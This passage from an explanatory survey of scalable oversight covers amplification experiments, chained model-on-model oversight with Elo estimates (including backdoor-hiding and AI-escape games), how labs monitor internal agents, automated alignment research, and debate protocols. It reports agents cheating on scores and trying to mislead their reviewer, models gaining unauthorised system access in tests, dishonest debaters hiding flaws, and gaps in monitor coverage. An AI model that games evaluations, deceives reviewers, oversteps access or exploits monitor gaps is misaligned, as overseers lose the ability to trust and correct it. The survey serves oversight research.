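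In the first experiments, 32 graduates did all the answering and criticising, with 64 multiple-choice questions per task. On school mathematics, people answering alone got 66% right, first-level critics 83% and second-level critics 91%. A second-level critique takes about as much work as five separate answers, and a majority vote of five answers scored 82%, so extra effort alone could account for nearly two-thirds of the second-level critics' gain over people answering alone. On civil service examination questions, second-level critics scored 86% and the five-answer vote 84%, a difference of one or two questions.

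Wen and colleagues then had models write the answers and critiques, while people made only the final judgment. On harder mathematics, people alone scored 44%, and the answers from the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, were right 63% of the time. People who read its answers and critiques scored 70%, compared with 64% for the model when it judged the same kind of material. Unlike the reviewers studied by Recchia and colleagues, they did better than they would have by accepting the model's view. Adding another level of critique lowered the human score to 66%, but on an English test with the same model, it raised the score from 64% to 72%. These changes are only three to five questions, so they don't settle whether the extra level helps.

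The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Systematic errors would appear in the questions it always got wrong, where all the answers and critiques might mislead the human in the same way.

When models did all the judging, they seldom found the right answer if both of the answers they read were wrong. In such cases, Qwen2.5-14B was right 1.1% of the time as a first-level critic and 1.3% at the third level, while Gemma 2 9B fell from 13.6% to 2.7%. Extra levels of critique mostly confirmed the shared mistake, though these are small models from 2024 and stronger ones may do better.

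*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a training design that removes people from the tree of subtasks. A single model either solves a task or hands parts of it to new copies of itself, which may do the same. The model also writes the criteria for scoring each part. It earns rewards for solving the parts, for dividing the work usefully, and for writing criteria whose scores match verified results. The environment scores the finished task, so the model's own scoring can be checked against an external result. Christiano and colleagues included a human because they wanted to train models on tasks that have no such external score.

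### Tasks that do not split cleanly

Splitting a task assumes that someone can do the parts separately. Wu and colleagues' model summarised a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal because a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage. A labeller judging the next summary up would see the proposal in the text being summarised and have no reason to question it. Other information is lost because it is spread too thinly, such as small signs of growing resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

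The 625-piece review can miss the double payment in the same way. Suppose one piece of the program sends the money and another marks the refund as paid. Each piece is correct on its own, but a second press of the button between the two steps can send the money again. Every assistant could answer its question correctly without anyone finding this fault.

One remedy is to pass more context down the tree. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages, which helps with what has already happened but not with a detail that becomes important only later. The human can also split the question instead of the text, which Christiano and colleagues point out a person can do without reading a whole document. A reviewer might ask for every place where the program sends money, and then ask what happens if each of those steps runs twice. The second question would expose the double payment,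 but only if she or an assistant thinks to ask it.

Christiano and colleagues also reply that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all. The copies can work one after another, and the trained model can treat the problem as a whole because it doesn't have to repeat the team's steps. This answers the worry that good reasoning rarely divides into neat pieces. The reply is weaker for faults that the team never finds, because the model then learns from the team's answers that there is no fault. To find them, the model would have to generalise beyond its teacher, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments sometimes did.

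They also argue that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of X would not have. But colleagues share years of context, while each copy gets only its own question. And the copies will have no interests of their own only if training worked, which is part of what the overseer is trying to check.

Keeping the parts separate can also reduce bias. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model answer subquestions without seeing the original question, so that a conclusion it already leaned towards couldn't influence each answer. The final step could still ignore answers that didn't fit that conclusion. More context would have prevented the mistake about the marriage proposal, but it also makes this kind of bias easier.

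Researchers still disagree about how much decomposition will help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers decomposition for research tasks that have no clear test of success, because human judgment is limited and small improvements to it probably won't be enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that subtasks can be underspecified or lose context, and leaves open which tasks can be usefully split.

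### Where the unaided human remains

Iterated amplification relies on human judgment to split questions, answer the smallest ones and combine the results. The experiments replaced different parts of this work.

| Experiment | Splitting | Smallest questions | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Program | Correct answers supplied | Program, and a model imitating it |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed rule | Model trained on human feedback | Model trained on human feedback |
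| Wen and colleagues, with AI critiques | None | Model answers the whole question | Person |
| *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* | Model | Model | Model, with an outside score at the end |

None of the four had a person do all three jobs, so they provide little evidence about how human errors at one stage would affect the others.

The person who splits a question decides what the assistants examine. Once X is capable enough, it could propose the subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, but the human would then depend on X to point out where X's own work might be wrong. At the bottom of the tree, X first learns from answers the human gives without help. X copies any systematic error in those answers, and every larger answer that uses X's work can inherit it. When the assistants' reports conflict, the person who combines them is in the position of Goldman's novice.

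People can at least inspect part of the tree. Wu and colleagues note that a reader who doubts a fact in a book summary can trace it back to the original passage. In the refund example, the reviewer would follow four steps instead of checking 625 answers, but has to know which claim to doubt. Debate leaves that choice to an opponent who is rewarded for finding the weak branch.

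## Can each generation of models oversee the next?

Nested oversight replaces the overseer at each step, rather than giving the overseer assistants as amplification does. People check a model slightly more capable than they are, and each model that passes checks a stronger one. Each overseer then faces a small capability gap, even if the gap between the first human and the last model is large. In the software company, the junior would review an engineer slightly ahead of her, who would review someone slightly ahead of him, and so on up to the senior. But every review has to succeed, because an untrustworthy engineer who gets through will review the next one.

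### Scoring skill at oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would hold. They treat oversight as a game in which the system tries to get past the overseer and the overseer tries to stop it. Skill at each role is an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts who will win. If the overseer's score is O and the system's is S, then

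P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the two sides have equal scores, 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

A model's general capability, g, is a separate Elo score. Engels and colleagues took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that general capability affects skill at a role, E, in three stages:

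- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

On the lower plateau, the player can't play at all, and slightly more general capability doesn't help. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. On the upper plateau, the player has nothing left to learn, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Between the plateaus, each point of general capability adds α points of skill.

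Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The scores of programs written by different models roughly followed the predicted curve, and levelled off once the models found the winning strategy, which is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 and 16.

### The four oversight games

They then fitted separate lines for the overseer and its opponent in four games and used those lines to estimate success against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

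| Game | The overseer wins if | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify and vote out the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge picks the correct side after three rounds between two models | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The attacker fails to hide a working fault in a program, or the overseer flags it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A third model, narrating a story about an AI company, rules that the AI has not escaped | 9.4% |

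Success means the overseer wins at every step of the chain, with the number of steps chosen to give the best odds. Debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and its 51.7% is barely above that. In Backdoor Code, the overseer can win without noticing anything, because many attackers fail to produce a fault that works.

The games also differ in which side benefits as models improve. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did about as well as weaker ones. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the attackers benefited because stronger models produced working faults more often, but the faults that worked were no harder to spot.

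The estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the models tested. The strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had a general score of 1377, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had 1103, a gap of 274. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 400 and assumed that no model reaches the upper plateau before then.

The games test whether an overseer can beat an opponent instructed to deceive it. They leave out training, so they don't test whether the overseer can make a stronger model trustworthy. An overseer that catches every dishonest successor prevents harm, but the chain still has no next overseer. However, a real successor may not try to deceive its overseer, and the chain might then fail less often than these figures suggest.

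### How many steps help

A simplified example shows when extra steps are worthwhile. Suppose the target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. The game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, so it beats an equally capable opponent 85% of the time. Suppose also that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

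With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind on capability, but the game gives it a 300-point advantage. It is therefore 100 points behind overall and wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer is 100 points ahead overall and wins 64% of the time, so both win 0.64² = 41% of the time.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance at each step, with the advantage | Whole chain, with the advantage | Whole chain, without it |
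|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 72% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% | 2% |

Oversight is easier when each model is only slightly more capable than its overseer, but smaller steps mean more of them, and oversight has to succeed at every one. In this example, two steps work best. Without the overseer's advantage, the overseer is more likely to fail than succeed at every step, however small, so adding steps only lowers the chance of overseeing the final model successfully.

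Larger gaps need longer chains. With the same 300-point advantage and a gap of 1,000 points, oversight succeeds less than 2% of the time in one step and about 11% of the time in five steps.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for as long as they kept building stronger systems. Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of never failing falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. A process that works 90% of the time is more likely than not to have failed at least once after seven uses.

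### When one error leads to another

Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors worse or better. If the two overseers in the example always succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 64% of the time instead of 41%. This might happen if there are some kinds of dishonesty that all of these models can spot and others that none can.

Dependence between the checks does harm when an overseer passes on a weakness. The first overseer might approve a successor that is honest but has a blind spot, which makes the second check less reliable. If the second check's chance of success falls from 64% to below 56%, the two-step chain's chance falls below about 36% (0.64 × 0.56), which is worse than the single step it was supposed to improve on.

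*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen at a company where coding agents write software and other models help review it. Agents read the existing code before adding to it, so coding habits gradually spread into the tests that reviewers rely on. Suppose the first model in the refund example writes tests that press the refund button only once. The next model learns what a proper test looks like from those tests, and a third uses them to check new code. The faulty program passes every time, even though none of the models tries to hide the double payment.

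Replacing a model creates another problem, because the company has tuned its monitors to the old model's behaviour. The monitors therefore fit worst when the new model arrives, which is also when nested oversight depends on them most. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company. They show that these failures are plausible, but not how common they are.

### How developers use models to check models

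Models already supply verdicts for training, as in Constitutional AI, and in some debate training the judge is an older model than the debaters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of the company's reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules its models train on. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. People decided what to do about flagged environments, and in some cases they dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitor as false alarms, which kept the flawed environments in training for longer.

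Older models also monitor the agents that developers use internally. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, both older than Claude Opus 5, according to a summary of its August 2026 risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). Opus 4.8 reviews 25% of the consequential actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other tool use. Further filtering removes likely false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, but the review comes about 30 minutes later, when the company may already have accepted the agent's change.

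Outsiders can't tell how well this works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those warnings pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

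The people at the end of the process also have to judge the monitor's reports. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows one operator running one software platform. Extra AI reviewers and monitors helped, but the operator could not assume their output was true. The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see directly, such as backups and automated recovery.

### Models that do alignment research

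A capable overseer might also correct the faults it finds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested the idea on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

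For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark was scored like the performance gap recovered, with the original model as the baseline and a perfect result as the ceiling.

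The evaluator took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five benchmarks. For two benchmarks, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 combine to 0.6, but 0.9 and 0 combine to 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by raising one score and ignoring the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. All ten leading methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and those selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the humans' best. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best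 of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The methods reduced the ability to follow instructions on all ten tasks, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, a loss that the safety scores don't show. The methods still passed the capability check because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A second review found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Eight agents tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the reviewer was Opus 4.8 checking other copies of Opus 4.8, and the count includes only the cheating it caught.

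Another experiment came closer to nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

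### Should people hand over alignment research?

Part of the case for doing so is that human safety researchers may not keep pace if models speed up the development of their successors. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times that by 2025. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Thirty runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

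Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that people can aim to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, then let that model work out how to align a superhuman system. The first model people have to align would then be closer to their own ability, but they would still have to establish that it deserves their trust.

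Current models may not be reliable enough to oversee their successors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. Testing may not reveal the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. A new model that passes its audit may therefore still be unfit to audit its successor.

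The main disagreement is about how much of alignment research people can measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, so a flawed human judgment couldn't make a bad method look successful. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* on the opposite case, where nobody has a reliable test and an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so studying them would take far longer than the half-hour training runs in this experiment. Capability research usually gets faster feedback, so alignment could still fall behind if both kinds of research were automated.

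The results so far support giving agents well-defined repairs to make, but offer much less support for letting them decide what needs repairing or whether a successor model is safe.

### The human at the start of the chain

The first overseer's ability still matters several steps later. In the two-step example, if the first overseer were 100 points more capable, the total gap would fall from 400 to 300 and the chain's best chance of success would rise from 41% to about 50%.

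The human's standards may matter more than their ability, because a chain of models can pass on a systematic error, as iterated amplification can. If the people at the start prefer confident answers to properly cautious ones, each model may approve a successor that shares this preference. Each approval would still count as a win for the overseer in the game. Better detection at later steps wouldn't help, because the models would be judging accurately by a standard that was wrong from the start.

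In Chen and colleagues' study, people could let the agents choose the methods, but had to decide for themselves what to measure. The researchers looked at about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. When they had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The human decision to use several different benchmarks therefore affected whether the agents found a real fix.

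People can also rejoin the chain later. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results, so that a person could check what it had tried. This works as long as the person can understand the paper. A person reading a paper by the fourth model in a chain would face the whole capability gap that the intermediate overseers were meant to divide into smaller steps.

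## How does debate between equals help a weaker judge?

Debate tries to make the judge's task smaller without changing the judge's ability. The judge rules only on the point where the two debaters end up disagreeing. If they disagree about a program's refund button, for example, a manager can test that button instead of assessing the whole program. Theorists have worked out which questions two debaters can narrow down this way, how much work the debaters must do, and how much is left for the judge.

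### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei described a simple version of the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without running a debate.

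Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures, because each debater picks the strongest reply and the debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. The best first move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is good evidence of which move is best, and a novice can count the score.

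The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, liars tend to lose, and training therefore pushes both agents towards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds. Unlike in ordinary debating, they let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Otherwise a debater could win by making more claims than the opponent has time to answer. Human judges may find this rule unnatural, since they may still believe a convincing point after the opponent has shown that a different one is misleading.

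The debaters state their answers first because a liar who can change its answer during the debate is much harder to beat. In a small test with programs in all three roles, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit.

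### What a limited judge can decide in principle

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the question, n. Polynomial growth, such as n², is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, quickly becomes unmanageable. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no.

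Working alone, H can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution x and H only checks it, H can decide the problems in NP, such as whether a workable timetable exists. With two agents, Alice proposes x, Bob replies with an objection y, and Alice is right if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes,

where q is the question. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with n, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, provided both sides play optimally. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so these problems can involve exponentially many steps.

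A judge can settle a dispute about so many steps because the debaters can keep halving the number of steps in dispute. Suppose the refund program has handled 1,024 refunds of $20 and paid number 700 twice. Alice, who wrote the program, claims it paid out $20,480. Bob, the other senior engineer, knows the total is $20,500. The manager has time to look up only one refund in the bank's records.

Alice must state the total after 512 refunds, and she says $10,240. Bob agrees, so the error must come later. She then gives the total after 768 refunds as $15,360. Bob knows it was $15,380, so he disputes the stretch from 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so ten rounds narrow it from 1,024 refunds to one. The manager looks up that refund, number 700, finds two payments, and rules for Bob. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct figures throughout, and any refund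 Bob ended up disputing would have matched the records.

Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a million steps take about 20 rounds and 2ⁿ steps take n. The debaters must be able to write down the state at each midpoint, so the method needs polynomial memory.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since no real model plays optimally and no human is a fixed procedure. The judge must also be able to check the last step. They imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof that ends with the inference that the free functor is unique because it is a left adjoint and left adjoints are unique. Someone who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. In Goldman's vocabulary, the inference is exoteric even though its premises are esoteric. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement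 that only looks logical. Much expert reasoning also weighs many pieces of evidence together and may never reduce to a single inference.

### Why the debaters have to be equal

Bob wins the refund dispute only because he knows the true total at every midpoint. If he were a weaker engineer, he might dispute the wrong half, and the manager would find a correct refund and rule for Alice. Irving and colleagues therefore want debaters of about equal strength, and suggest using the same network for both. The speaking order could still give one debater an advantage, but developers can measure this and run each debate in both orders.

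Equal ability isn't enough if telling the truth takes more work than lying. The PSPACE result assumes both debaters have unlimited computation. With real limits, Alice might be able to invent a false claim in seconds that Bob would need centuries to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules that prevent this. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

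In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. For example, Alice would list all 1,024 running totals of a sum at once, and Bob would point to number 700. The debaters can also cross-examine each other by questioning separate copies that haven't seen the rest of the exchange. This makes it harder for a liar to change a claim's meaning to suit the latest objection, because the copies have to give consistent answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have long legal contracts in mind, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert could read every draft produced in training.

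The method works only if the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the first condition may credit the debaters with too much ability. On the second, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short when an AI judges the steps but far too long to write out in steps that a human can judge. The debaters then have to divide the claim into parts and explore only one path, as with halving, and Bob again has to know which part is wrong.

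### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. According to a summary of later work from the UK AI Security Institute, the dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little effort but forces the honest debater to solve a much harder problem.

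Suppose Bob is sure that Alice's total is wrong but can't work out the total at any midpoint. He has to guess which half to dispute each time, and his chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong even once, the manager finds a correct refund and rules for Alice. Bob could instead say that there is an error somewhere, but the manager can't reject Alice's total on that basis, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any total.

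Giving Bob the same ability as Alice doesn't help him find the error, because she may not know where it is either. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If Alice claims that the number is prime and divides the possible factors into ranges, Bob can know that she is wrong but have no practical way to say which range contains a factor. He could show the judge the quick test instead, but in less formal subjects he may have nothing similar to show, for instance if he has only a well-trained sense that the conclusion is false.

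### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and others proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that Bob wouldn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, defends a claim. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability.
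3. The prover picks a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

The rounds continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose Alice's argument depends on 100 smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% probability of being true. Alice can't gain by challenging any of these figures, because whichever claim she picks is true 99% of the time. But if the probabilities are independent, the chance that all 100 claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Without finding the error, Bob has shown that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

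But a dishonest Bob could also give 99% to each of 100 claims that are all true. Alice would have to show that the right figure is 100%, and checking one claim hardly distinguishes 99% from 100%. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. This rules out an argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails, but may allow one based on many pieces of evidence that mostly agree.

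Prover-estimator debate handles obfuscated arguments by limiting which arguments count. An honest debater with a correct but fragile argument has to find a sturdier one, which may not exist.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so trained debaters might still lie on a small share of them. And although Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, the reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, in which case training would have to find a new reply each time she changed strategy.

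### How much an argument depends on each part

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that removes both limits. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one at random, with probabilities the protocol prescribes, and the debate moves to that claim. At the last level, a person judges the claim.

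One example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 do. If the majority actually goes the other way, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper could overturn the majority, and a random check would have a 2% chance of finding it.

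The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Suppose each smaller claim has a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ = 50. Bob picks each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

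In an argument with d levels, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the protocol caps ρ at 4 and the argument has five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 3,070 times would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time, with one human judgment per debate. If each step has 99 smaller claims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

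Bob, the critic, needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims, but not which of those claims are false. It therefore matters less whether he is as capable as Alice, although an honest Alice still has to answer every smaller question correctly. Each side's best strategy is also the same whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

The saving disappears when every part matters, as in the 625-piece review of the refund program. With five parts at each of four levels, ρ = 5 and ρᵈ = 625, so Bob does no better than picking a piece at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can substantially improve on ρᵈ if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use knowledge of how they reach their answers. For fragile arguments such as security reviews, the critic must still be able to find the fault.

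### How much judging is needed

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read from the question and the record of the debate to decide correctly. The main result is that O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, so the number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice, which is information supplied in advance that can depend on the question's length but not its content.

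After the debate, Alice does the judge's work by writing down every step of the calculation needed to decide who won. Bob then points to one step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has m steps, each combining two bits, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which step Bob means and 3 more to check it. That comes to 13 bits for a calculation of 1,024 steps and 23 bits for one of a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long needs only about 20 queries. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. The method can need more, such as about 43 queries if the judge's calculation has n² steps for an n-bit question. This is still very few, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation and a judge who never misreads a bit.

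Debate takes far more work when human judgment is noisy. The 2023 paper on doubly efficient debate includes a version for steps on which people disagree. In its example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, someone must judge whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. One debater, Alice, states the probability that a person would say yes, perhaps 75%. To choose which answer to continue with, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole number from the sum, and the answer is yes if what remains is no more than 0.75. Neither debater can control the draw, whereas in the 2018 version a liar could choose a series of individually plausible outcomes that led to a very improbable result.

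If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge puts the question to many people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. The number of answers needed depends on K, which limits how much the final result can change when individual judgments shift. With K = 1, if the probability of a yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than one point. The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number (this d is unrelated to the number of levels), and collects

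r = 192 d² log 100

answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million, using the natural logarithm. For K = 10, it is about 2 billion.

The judge needs so many human answers because it has to detect an error of 1/(4d), or 1/600 when K = 1, and halving that error requires four times as many answers. As the theorem was meant to show, the number does not grow with the length of the argument. A more careful proof might reduce it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the different constants in their computer-checked version. But nobody will collect millions of human answers to settle one dispute. In practice, a model trained to predict human answers would supply most of them, and they would contain any systematic errors it had learned.

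### When the judge is wrong

In the noisy protocol, Alice wins if her figure matches the share of people who say yes, so even 20 million honest answers would measure only what people think. If 75% of people wrongly believe that a study is flawed, the correct figure for her to report is 75%.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges would be biased, because people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions, or identifying the questions on which judges can't be trusted. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of eleven judges is right 92% of the time.

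Now suppose that the judges share a misconception that affects one question in five. They are still right 70% of the time on average.

| Questions | Share of all questions | One judge is right | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| Shared misconception | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 81% |

The panel does better overall but much worse on the questions where the judges share a misconception. As more judges are added, it becomes almost always wrong on those questions and almost always right on the others, which brings its overall accuracy closer to 80%. A unanimous panel could also make developers too confident in those wrong verdicts.

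Debate may make this worse, because a liar has some choice over where the dispute ends. If a judge misjudges 1% of the steps in a 1,024-step argument, a liar has about ten places to put an error that the judge would miss. The judge might therefore be wrong in nearly every debate with a liar who knows those places. An honest opponent could warn the judge about such a mistake, but a judge who is sure of the mistaken belief may reject the warning.

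The 2023 paper leaves open whether its guarantees hold when the judge gives wrong answers on some fixed set of questions. Debate therefore reduces how much the weaker judge has to evaluate, but still depends on the judge being right about the final step.

### What else the judge learns

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a belief that nobody has tested. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is unsafe using only true evidence, chosen to also suggest that maintenance was neglected. The opponent has no reason to object to that suggestion, because the debate isn't about the cause.

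Holland and colleagues write the debater's total reward as

U = Φ + λΨ,

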